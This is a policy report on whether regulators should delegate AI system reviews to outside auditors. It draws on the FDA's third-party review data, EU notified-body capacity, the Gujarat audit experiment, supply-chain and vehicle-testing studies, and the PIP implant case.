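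Back-checks catch defects the auditors missed, and they are also how the regulator learns whether the auditors are good. That is a reason to keep them even if the auditors seem good, though a finance ministry might then want to cut them because 60,000 hours of work would catch only two more defects. In 200 back-checks, the regulator would find about 2 missed defects if the auditors were as good as its own staff, and about 14 if they found only 20% of defects.

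By the example's rough figures, the regulator would need 300,000 hours to review all 1,000 systems itself. Using auditors cuts this by 70%, to 90,000 hours, with back-checks, and by 90%, to 30,000 hours, without them. But if the auditors also take 300 hours per system, the total work with back-checks rises to 390,000 hours, most of which the providers pay for.

### What the example leaves out

A regulator rarely has to choose at random. Suppose complaints and sales figures let it pick systems that are twice as likely as average to be defective. Working alone, it would then review 60 defective systems and catch 54. To match that, the auditors would have to find 44% of defects if the regulator still chose its back-checks at random, or about 28% if it targeted them equally well. Delegation therefore helps a regulator less when it can already tell where problems are likely, as the pollution inspectors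 in Gujarat often could.

The count of defects also leaves out the trust that people place in a certificate. If the regulator works alone, 73 defective systems escape detection, but only 3 of them are certified. A careful employer might test the other 70 before use because they have no certificate. With auditors who find 20% of defects, 66 defective systems escape, all of them certified. If a certificate makes a defective system even 12% more harmful, for instance because more employers buy it or fewer check its results, these auditors do more harm than good. With auditors who find 90%, only 8 defective systems are certified, and a certificate would have to make each one more than 13 times as harmful to cancel the benefit.

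The comparison changes again if the law bars sale until someone has reviewed the system. The regulator alone would then let 273 systems onto the market in the first year, 3 of them defective, while 700 waited, about 630 of them sound. With outside auditors, all 900 sound systems could go on sale that year, along with 8 or 66 defective ones. Delegation would therefore put more defective products on sale, but people would get the sound ones sooner. Earlier access may be worth a lot for a program that detects tumours and much less for a CV tool when many others are already available.

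The example also sets aside no hours for enforcement. If each defect led to a 100-hour case, 92 defects would take 9,200 hours, compared with 2,700 for the 27 that the regulator would find alone. But many providers would fix a defect as soon as the auditor pointed it out, and the regulator would never hear of it. Others would dispute the finding, and auditors would also fail some sound systems by mistake, which would lead to appeals.

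### The FDA's outside reviewers

The FDA's scheme covers devices that take the shorter route to market, based on equivalence to a device already on sale. The maker of an eligible device can first take its application to an outside organisation, which reviews it by the FDA's criteria and recommends a decision. The FDA then has 30 days to make the final decision. If the review is good, an FDA supervisor should only have to read the reviewer's memo. Congress created the scheme in 1997 to make reviews faster and more efficient, and FDA staff were supposed to spend the time they saved on riskier devices.

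Few companies use the FDA's third-party review program. The table combines figures from the agency's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*, which runs to March 2026, with totals from its *Performance Report to Congress* for 2025. Years are US fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications by this route | 3,976 | 3,657 | 4,151 |
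| Applications through outside reviewers | 77 | 68 | 67 |
| Share through outside reviewers | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Average days to a decision, outside reviewers | 158 | 149 | 141 |
| Average days to a decision, all applications | 127 | 139 | Not yet known |
| Days the FDA itself spent on outside-reviewed files | 31 | 29 | 41 |
| FDA requests for more information, per outside-reviewed file | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

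Outside review would have removed less than 2% of the FDA's caseload on this route even if it had saved the agency all its work on these applications. Two companies handled 65 of the 67 applications in 2025, so most of the organisations that the FDA recognises and supervises handled few or none.

Outside review was also slower for the device makers, although the scheme is limited to simpler devices. Most of the time passed before the FDA received the file. In 2023 the outside reviewers took 102 days on average, including the time makers took to correct their applications. Some makers might have spent part of that time on corrections even without outside review, before applying directly to the FDA.

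The average for the first half of fiscal 2026 was only 106 days, but that covers just the 28 of 43 applications that have a decision, and quick cases finish first. FDAnews' *FDA Misses Its Third-Party Review Time Goal* reported an earlier drop, from 170 days in 2018 to 126 in 2022, but the average rose to 158 in 2023.

The FDA usually takes about a month to do its own part of the work on an outside-reviewed file, compared with a goal of 90 days for an ordinary application. This suggests that the agency does less work on outside-reviewed files, but a review that takes 30 days could require two hours of staff time or 50. The published figures don't include staff hours, so they can't show how much labour the scheme saves.

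The FDA often repeated the outside reviewers' work. In a 2018 plan to improve the scheme, it acknowledged that it had routinely re-reviewed applications for many types of device. It aimed for at least 85% of outside-reviewed applications to need no substantive second review by late 2021. Booz Allen treated FDA holds to request more information as a sign of repeated work. The share of files put on hold fell from 57% in 2018 to 44% in 2019 and 35% in 2020. Since 2023 there has been about one request for every three or four files. If each request led to a full second review, the FDA would still be redoing about twice as much as it intended.

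The true figure may be lower, because not every request leads to a full second review. The FDA examined its requests from 2018 and 2019 and found that makers or reviewers could often resolve the problem with an explanation, without new data. Common problems included product labels, performance tests and the reviewers' own memos. Booz Allen noticed that labels and performance tests also cause trouble in applications that go straight to the FDA.

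Some of the FDA's checks clearly mattered. From October 2022 to March 2026, the agency closed 233 outside-reviewed applications, all of which the reviewers had recommended for clearance. The FDA cleared 203 and refused 9, and most of the other 21 were withdrawn. If the FDA had accepted every recommendation without checking, the nine refused devices could have gone on sale. A refusal doesn't prove that a device was dangerous, only that the FDA did not find it equivalent to an existing one. The reviewers' record doesn't prove that they were lenient either, since makers can fix or drop a weak application before it reaches the FDA.

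Few companies took part, partly because the FDA repeated the outside reviewers' work. In a law firm commentary, *If at First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Try Again*, Hunt (2018) called the scheme "grossly underutilized" and said that the few participants gained little speed because the FDA re-reviewed their applications. Low take-up can in turn make the reviews worse, because staff at an organisation that sees three applications a year get little practice. It also leaves the FDA with little evidence on which to trust them. Outside reviewers also know less than FDA staff, who can consult confidential databases on the history of similar devices. An AI auditor who couldn't see a regulator's complaint files would have the same disadvantage.

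The FDA's 2018 plan included a way to reduce the checks gradually. At first, the agency would re-review everything from a new reviewer. After a set number of good results, it would accept several reviews in a row and then audit one after the decision. The gaps between audits would grow as the reviewer's record improved, and a bad result could bring back full checks. This is a sensible way to use limited hours, but it depends on reviewers handling many applications. If the FDA wanted to see ten good reviews first, a reviewer who handled three applications a year would face full checks for more than three years.

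Supervision has the same problem, because much of the work stays the same however many systems are audited. In the worked example, 10,000 hours of supervision come to 10 hours for each of the 1,000 systems. If providers sent only 20 systems to auditors and the regulator still spent 10,000 hours on supervision, it would spend 500 hours per system, more than the 300 a review takes. Even without back-checks, the regulator would save time only if providers sent at least about 36 systems. A voluntary scheme such as California's SB 813 could easily create more work than it removes if few companies join.

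### When the queue moves to the assessors

In the worked example, the auditors need 300,000 hours to review every system. If each auditor works 1,500 hours a year on reviews, finishing within a year takes 200 full-time auditors. If the country has only 50, they can finish 250 reviews a year, which is fewer than the regulator could do alone. The last provider then waits four years. The providers now queue at private firms, which can raise their prices and choose their clients, so a small provider with a messy file may wait the longest.

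The EU could face this problem with AI in medical devices. In October 2025, Team-NB, the association of the notified bodies that assess medical devices, warned the European Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the AI Act and delay new products (Team-NB, 2025; reported in Taylor, 2025). Team-NB expected unclear rules to lead to incomplete applications, which could need extra rounds of questions and review. It also worried that overly detailed qualification requirements would force its members to hire many more specialists.

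The supply of outside reviewers depends first on the public authorities they are meant to relieve, because reviewers must wait for those authorities to designate them as notified bodies. A body that already assesses medical devices needs a separate designation under the AI Act, according to VPH Institute's *Team-NB published a position paper on European Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that handle designation. Germany's law to carry out the AI Act passed its last parliamentary stage only in July 2026. That month, *KI-MIG*, a statement from the country's association of testing companies, TÜV-Verband, called for the authorities to build up capacity quickly.

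In 2026 Team-NB warned that the designation of bodies might not begin until early 2027, because the EU and its member states first had to adopt detailed rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before August 2028. Team-NB expected bottlenecks as the deadline approached and complained that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. The lack of harmonised standards would make the assessments more complex.

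If Team-NB is right about the timing, few if any bodies will have a designation under the AI Act itself before 2027. The most recent count of potential candidates, from a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026), is 51, which includes every notified body for medical devices and diagnostic tests. Not all of them will want to assess AI, and a body that tests blood-sugar meters may know nothing about face recognition. Existing bodies have a temporary power to assess AI in the products they already cover, which should ease the shortage until early 2028.

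Team-NB has a reason to stress the danger, because it represents companies that want simpler designation and has asked the Commission to consider compensation for their rising costs. There is also some evidence of spare capacity. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* that notified bodies reduced their staff because they had less work. A few years earlier, there were long queues for medical-device certificates. The remaining staff could take on more files, but experts in implants or sterilisation would need training before they could judge a machine-learning model, and the bodies would have to replace anyone they had let go.

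Auditors are also scarce outside product safety. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) found that demand for AI audits far exceeded the supply of capable auditors, and that competition for them could make audits slower and more expensive. It recommended public money for training, but noted that auditors would be hard to train before anyone had settled what an audit should examine. In 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups used the shortage as an argument against AB 1405, saying that the field lacked both qualified staff and widely accepted methods.

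Illinois has set a deadline for auditing AI developers. In a July column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objected that the state's law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. The shortage may be less serious there than it sounds, because the law probably covers only a handful of developers, which a few good teams could audit. But those teams would need the same scarce experts that developers, the AI Office and the British institute want to hire. If an audit firm recruits ten people from a public institute, the country gains no capacity.

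AI tools could shorten the queue. Notified bodies already use AI, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, a November 2026 report from a conference on AI in regulation. Suppose such tools cut a full review from 300 hours to 100 without making it less accurate. Reviewing the 1,000 systems in the example would then take about 67 auditors instead of 200. But a regulator with the same tools could review 900 systems by itself and catch 81 defects. Delegation would catch more than that only if the auditors found more than half of all defects, compared with 11% without the tools.

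## Why do outside auditors pass what should fail?

In the worked example, delegation helped only if the auditors found enough of the defects. An auditor may miss a defect, or may find it and pass the system anyway. The certificate looks the same either way, so a regulator needs other evidence to tell which happened.

### Causes of a false pass

The table applies six possible causes to a CV tool that should have failed.

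| Cause | What happens | What it would look like in data |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the audited firm | The auditor softens a finding because the provider pays the fee | The same auditor reports fewer faults when the client pays than when someone else does |
| Competition for clients | The provider can go to a more lenient auditor | Pass rates rise with the number of rival auditors, and clients leave after a fail |
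| Lack of skill | The auditor doesn't notice that forty test CVs are too few | Trained teams find more faults, and it makes little difference who pays |
| Restricted access | The auditor never sees the training data | The missed faults are mostly ones that documents and black-box tests can't reveal |
| Vague criteria | The law says "fair", and the auditor picks the most flattering measure | Auditors agree on the measurements but reach different verdicts |
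| Scope that misses the main risk | The audit covers sex discrimination, but the tool marks down older applicants | A repeat audit confirms the first result, while complaints concern something else |

An auditor that passes 98% of tools may be lenient or may have careful clients, and the regulator needs a second measurement of the same tools to tell which. Even errors that always favour the client don't prove dishonesty, because an unskilled auditor who overlooks faults also errs in the client's favour. The best clue to dishonesty is a change in the auditor's results when the client no longer controls the fee.

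Several causes can also combine. For example, if the criteria are vague, a lenient auditor can defend almost any verdict, and a back-check will rarely prove that it was dishonest.

### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor cares only about money. It stays honest if

p × L > G

where *p* is the chance that the regulator catches a false pass, *L* is what the auditor then loses, and *G* is what it gains from leniency. The gain includes fees from a client who would otherwise leave, plus the cost of any tests the auditor skips. The loss can include fines, accreditation and future business.

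Suppose an auditor gains €30,000 by passing a defective CV tool and, as in the worked example, a back-check finds 90% of defects. If the regulator back-checks a fifth of the tools that pass, *p* is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the penalty has to exceed €30,000 ÷ 0.18, or about €167,000.

| Share of passed tools back-checked | Chance of catching a false pass | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | More than €67,000 |
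| 20% | 18% | More than €167,000 |
| 5% | 4.5% | More than €667,000 |
| 1% | 0.9% | More than €3.3 million |

When back-checks are rare, the penalty for a false pass has to be many times the gain from it, and a small audit firm may be unable to pay that much. If the firm can lose at most €500,000, the regulator has to back-check at least 6.7% of the tools the firm passes. If the regulator punishes only half of the false passes it discovers, the minimum doubles to 13%.

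The threat of losing accreditation does little to deter an auditor that has already broken the rules many times, because it can lose accreditation only once. Suppose accreditation is worth €500,000 and the regulator back-checks 20% of passed tools. The auditor's first false pass adds €90,000 to its expected loss and earns it €30,000. But if the auditor has already passed nine defective tools, the regulator will probably catch one of those anyway, so a tenth adds only about €15,000 to the expected loss, half the gain.

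The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, which may keep some auditors honest when nobody checks. It also covers only deliberate leniency. A larger fine won't help an auditor who can't get the training data, and it could lead a careful one to fail sound tools to be safe.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator, conducted alongside the team's experiment with extra inspections.

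Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

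Audit prices were a sign that the rules weren't working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants paid about 24,000 on average, and some people in the industry said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000 (about $200). At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review, so a false report carried little risk.

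The sample consisted of all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit by a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left 240 in the old one as a control group. The reform had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers chose an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Central pay.** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
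3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which visits the colleges would check.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

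Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some control plants without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' particle readings, 73% were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Honest measurement errors would have been more spread out. The pattern suggests that auditors made up numbers that would pass without being suspiciously low.

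| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, as a share of readings for all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't eliminate them. Auditors under the new system still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

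Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared the same firms' reports under each system and found that readings from the reformed group were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so lack of skill can't explain most of the false reports.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers measured pollution in both groups about six months after the last audits. They included plants that had not filed an audit report but left out those that had received extra inspections in the other experiment. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and here it was large. At plants whose waste water received no further treatment, the standard deviation for one common measure of water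 pollution was 203 milligrams per litre, nearly seven times the legal limit.

Most of the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution and the 2.7 percentage point rise in the share of readings within the legal limits were both small enough that they could be due to chance. The heaviest polluters reduced their pollution most, but many were still over the limit. They also had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was up to one and a half times the limit.

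The size of the average reduction is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports, because it depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They also found evidence that the extreme readings were genuine, such as the plants' records of earlier violations.

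Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mostly to health. The cost estimate is incomplete, and the value of cleaner air and water depends on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got a randomly assigned auditor, central pay and back-checks at the same time. A sample of 473 plants was too small to test each part separately and still get useful estimates.

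Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling during the first year, as the plants became cleaner. It then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, with no similar jump in the control group. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more honest, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison because something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks helped by themselves, since an audit firm's reports on control plants became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of the control plants it audited.

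The same audit firms reported differently under each system, so the results are unlikely to simply reflect better auditors joining the reformed one. The higher fee is also unlikely to have improved reports merely by giving firms more money for equipment or staff, since they could have spent that money at the control plants too.

The package changed all three quantities in the formula. Random assignment and central pay reduced *G*, because a plant could no longer replace its auditor and could reward it only with a bribe. Back-checks raised *p*. Accuracy pay and the higher fee raised *L*, since a dishonest auditor had more income to lose. This may explain why the reform succeeded with mild penalties. An auditor who dropped from the top half to the bottom quarter lost 17,500 rupees per audit (about $350), and in the first year there was no stated penalty for inaccurate reports.

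A regulator that copied only the 20% back-checks might therefore deter few false passes, because *G* would remain high if clients still chose and paid their auditors. Higher fees alone would probably do even less, because auditors could keep the extra money, or pass some of it back to their clients, and go on filing false reports.

The test also lasted only two years. Auditors and back-checkers who meet repeatedly may learn to cooperate, and the number of false reports could then rise again without the back-checks showing it.

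### Payment, training and scope in supply-chain audits

Large brands often hire auditors to check whether the factories that make their products follow rules on working hours, child labour, safety and pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large audit company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

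The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for factors such as the year, the size of the audit team and how many times the factory had been audited.

| Feature of the audit | Change in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| Factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
| Team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | 0.14 more |
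| All-female team, instead of all-male | 0.35 more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 0.4 more |
| Follow-up audit, instead of a routine one | 2.3 fewer |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

Audits paid for by the factory or its agent recorded 8% fewer violations than other audits. This may understate the effect of letting companies choose their auditors. All the audits came from one auditing firm, so the figure doesn't include the effect of factories looking for a more lenient firm. The brands also nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, which limited the factories' influence.

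Teams with more training in audit skills, such as how to detect false payroll records, also recorded more violations. Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not record significantly more. More experienced teams recorded more violations, though each additional year added less. A law that requires AI auditors to have degrees could therefore miss the skills that matter most.

The large drop in follow-up audits is partly due to their scope, because auditors usually return to the areas where they found problems before. Factories may also have fixed those problems, so the difference does not measure how much the auditors missed.

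Unannounced visits had little clear effect in the full sample. But when the researchers left out each factory's first audit, auditors recorded about 8% more violations on unannounced visits, a statistically significant difference. A factory that knows the audit date has time to hide a problem, much as an AI provider can prepare a special version of its software for a planned review.

The study's main weakness is that it had no back-checks, so Short and colleagues could see that some teams recorded fewer violations, but not whether those teams missed real ones or others were too strict. The audits were also not randomly assigned. The audit company said it chose teams by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, and further statistical tests showed no sign that the choice of teams had distorted the results.

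### Competition among vehicle testers

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so garages couldn't compete by charging less. But most of them also sold repairs, and a loyal customer could be worth far more than the test fee of $11 or $27. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

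Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles (about 320 metres) raised a garage's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points, after adjustment for the car's model, age and mileage and for the area. Since 93% of cars passed on average, roughly one in 80 cars that would have failed passed instead. The first competitor seems to have had about three times the average effect, which suggests that even a market with two auditors can become lenient.

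A busy area could have a higher pass rate for innocent reasons, so the researchers looked at where the effect was strongest:

- Competition didn't raise pass rates at facilities that tested only their owner's vehicles, such as a city's police cars. They had no customers to lose.
- The effect was almost three times the average for cars built before 2001. The rules for these cars made it easier for a mechanic to clear a stored fault code and pass the car. For newer cars the effect was close to zero.
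- New garages responded about four times as strongly as established ones, probably because they still had to win customers.
- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Together, these patterns make leniency a convincing explanation. But Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors at random, and they say they can't definitively show that competition caused the higher pass rates.

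They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in a fail if no garage had faced a nearby competitor, equal to only about 2% of the number of failed tests. Earlier studies of an older, more easily manipulated test estimated that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Nearby competition is therefore probably only a small part of the problem. Even a garage with no competitor within 0.2 miles wants repair business and can lose customers to garages farther away.

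In 2010, New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages. These audits, along with consumer complaints, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. For many garages, the risk of having a licence revoked or suspended may have been too small to outweigh years of repair income from a grateful customer.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

The main counter-argument is that auditors depend on their reputation. A certificate is valuable only if people believe it. If one false pass is discovered, customers may stop trusting all of the auditor's certificates, and the auditor could lose much more than any single client is worth. Reputation therefore adds to *L*, and a large auditor with many clients should have the most to lose.

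Concern for reputation can keep an auditor strict only if people outside the firm find out about its mistakes and enough clients want an auditor that others trust. A client who only needs a pass may prefer an auditor known for leniency.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, tested the argument with data from the Gujarat control group, where plants still chose their own auditors. Of the 17 audit firms whose accuracy they could measure, 15 reported less pollution on average than the back-checks found, and for seven of those the difference was too large to be chance. Accuracy varied widely, from firms that were about right to firms that underreported pollution by 1.5 standard deviations.

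More accurate auditors also seemed to earn more. An auditor more accurate than three-quarters of its competitors received about 12% more per audit than one more accurate than only a quarter of them, though with just 17 firms, this difference could be due to chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor were about 22% less likely to receive a costly penalty, such as an order to close, and this result was statistically stronger.

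Duflo and colleagues suggest that clean plants hire honest auditors to show the regulator that they have nothing to hide. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors were good. Reputation kept some honest auditors in business, but dirtier plants, which were also required to hire an auditor, could still choose lenient ones.

Reputation seems to have been even less effective at keeping vehicle tests accurate. Most car owners want to pass and have no reason to pay for a tester that others trust. In the supply-chain study, the brands did want accurate reports and the audit company had a reputation to protect, but audits still recorded fewer violations when the factory paid.

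A similar split could develop among CV tools. A careful provider that sells to large employers may pay more for a strict auditor if those employers read the report. A provider with a biased tool will look for a lenient auditor, especially if its customers only ask whether the tool has a certificate, and it may skip the audit if audits are voluntary. Reputation is therefore likely to be weakest as a safeguard for the products that most need a strict review.

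When there are only a few auditors, each has more to lose from a scandal, and outsiders can follow their records more easily. But recent American experience shows that even a very concentrated market does not reliably produce accurate reports without public oversight, as Duflo and colleagues point out.

### What carries over to AI

None of the three industries tested AI systems, but the incentives are similar. An AI provider usually chooses and pays its auditor, wants a pass and can go elsewhere next time. The size of the effects may be very different, so New York's 0.089 percentage points per competitor can't be used to predict how often AI auditors will give false passes.

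The biggest difference is that an AI regulator often has no equivalent of a pollution meter. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker measured the same substance at the same outlet with the same method, and the law set a numerical limit. Some AI tests come close to this. If an auditor reports that a CV tool scores men and women equally, a back-checker can run the same test CVs through the same version. This can be easier than checking a factory, because emissions change from day to day while a stored copy of the software stays the same.

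No instrument reading can settle whether a gap in scores is justified or whether a frontier model's safeguards are good enough. Two honest experts may disagree on these questions, so a different result from the back-checker does not prove that the auditor was lenient.

Suppose honest auditors disagree with the back-checker in 15% of cases, and lenient auditors in 40%. If the regulator back-checks ten reviews by each auditor and removes any auditor with three or more disagreements, it will remove 18% of the honest auditors and keep 17% of the lenient ones. With 50 back-checks per auditor and removal at 13 or more disagreements, it would remove only about 3% of the honest auditors and keep about 1% of the lenient ones. Checking 50 reviews per auditor may be possible for CV tools, but a handful of frontier developers will never produce 50 comparable audits for each auditor.

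Paying auditors for accuracy has a related problem. Pollution auditors earn this pay by matching a measurement. If AI auditors had to match a back-checker's opinion instead, they might learn to predict that opinion and leave out unusual concerns, even correct ones.

The emissions study also suggests that competition does more harm when a test is easy to manipulate. Competition had almost no effect on newer cars, which had to meet a stricter rule. In many AI audits, the auditor has far more freedom than a mechanic because they can choose the test data, the measure of fairness and the pass mark. Until detailed standards exist, client pressure could influence each of these choices without leaving an obviously false number in the report.

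Back-checks also fail if the product behaves differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had devices that detected tests and changed how the cars ran, as Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* explains. If a CV tool treated recognisable test CVs more fairly than real applications, an auditor and a back-checker could both honestly pass it. They would notice the difference only by comparing the test results with the tool's treatment of real applicants.

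Even accurate audits may not change how companies behave. In Gujarat, the plants that cut pollution were mainly those that risked closure or losing electricity. A frontier developer that faces only the small fines in Illinois may find it cheaper to accept a bad report than to fix the problem.

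## How has delegated review worked in other industries?

Governments have relied on private or company-employed reviewers for medical devices, aircraft, company accounts and electrical products. In the first three cases, reviewers approved something that later went badly wrong, and lawmakers then tightened supervision. US laboratories that test electrical products have had no failure on that scale, although they also depend on fees from the companies whose products they test.

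### Breast implants with a certified quality system

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants worldwide. Around 2000 its managers began filling some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel that safety standards required. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, explain that PIP hid this by keeping large purchases of industrial gel off its books and forging invoices so that it appeared to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. It also used the two gels at random, so a woman couldn't tell which one her implants contained unless a surgeon took them out.

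PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP had hired. EU law at the time required TÜV Rheinland to inspect PIP's quality system (the procedures for making the implants), examine the design file, and check afterwards that PIP still followed the procedures. Between 1998 and 2008 it carried out eight assessments and approved PIP every time. It announced every visit in advance, never physically inspected an implant and never audited the company's business records.

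The French regulator received information about possible problems in 2009, and investigators uncovered the fraud the next year. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Early studies suggested that they ruptured more often than other implants, and many women had them removed. PIP went bankrupt, so victims looked for others to sue, including the notified body.

TÜV Rheinland gave PIP a false pass, even if every procedure it saw was in order. A review of a quality system shows how a company says it works, and PIP lied about how it worked. An auditor of a CV tool could make the same mistake by approving the provider's testing procedures without running the software that employers use.

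### Who was liable?

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She lost in 2013, partly because she couldn't prove that her own implants contained industrial gel. An appeal court also ruled against her, holding that the assessment existed to let the manufacturer sell its products and created no duty to patients.

Germany's top civil court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the law required of notified bodies. In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the court ruled that they had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, they had to take all necessary steps. The court also found, contrary to the German appeal court, that their work was meant to protect patients.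 It left the question of when a careless notified body had to pay compensation to national law.

French courts took more than a decade to reach a fairly clear position:

- In 2013 a court held TÜV Rheinland liable and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeal court reversed this two years later, and women faced having to repay their damages, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).
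- In 2018 France's top court threw out the reversal and sent the case to a court in Paris, as Reuters reported.
- In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ordered payments of €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In May a further ruling found negligence and made 2,700 women eligible for compensation, as DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021) reports.
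- Appeal courts disagreed with each other that year, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), a statement from the defendant, so the top court had to rule on the matter again.
- In January 2024 the top court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made inspections that were unannounced or prompted by the facts, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

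Ordinary checks might not have exposed PIP. The judges in Aix-en-Provence said TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. But Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP forged its invoices to hide that discrepancy, so an auditor who trusted them might have missed the fraud. Asking the supplier for its sales figures, or cutting open a few implants from the warehouse, would have had a good chance of revealing it.

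The long court battle also weakened the threat of liability. A manager tempted to approve a doubtful client may not worry much about damages the firm might have to pay fifteen years later, especially if courts in the same country disagree about the law.

### Stricter rules and a shortage of reviewers

The scandal gave a strong push to a reform already under way. EU policymakers introduced surprise factory inspections as an interim measure, years before the full reform took effect, according to Citeline's *Surprise Inspections, And More, Coming Soon To The EU*. Two new laws followed in 2017, one for medical devices and one for diagnostic tests. They required manufacturers to provide better clinical evidence, including for devices already on sale, and required every notified body to reapply for designation under tougher criteria.

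About 80 notified bodies had certified devices under the old rules. Only 18 had a designation under the new device law in 2020, according to Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026). The number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, and has since passed 50. For several years, a small group of reviewers therefore had to apply stricter rules to new devices and reassess old ones.

Manufacturers have less choice than the number of bodies suggests. Of Team-NB's 41 members, only two had issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new laws by the end of 2025, while 33 had issued fewer than 300. A body may also be designated for only some kinds of device.

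The Commission paid for regular surveys of the queue. The latest figures, which run to the end of February 2026, are in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026):

| Medical devices, since the first designations | Number |
|---|---|
| Notified bodies | 52 |
| Applications | 31,902 |
| Signed contracts between manufacturers and notified bodies | 20,698 |
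| Certificates issued | 18,010 |
| Applications refused | 989 |

The gap of nearly 14,000 between applications and certificates does not measure how many applications are still waiting, because about 9,700 of the applications asked for changes to existing certificates, manufacturers withdrew others, and one application can lead to several certificates.

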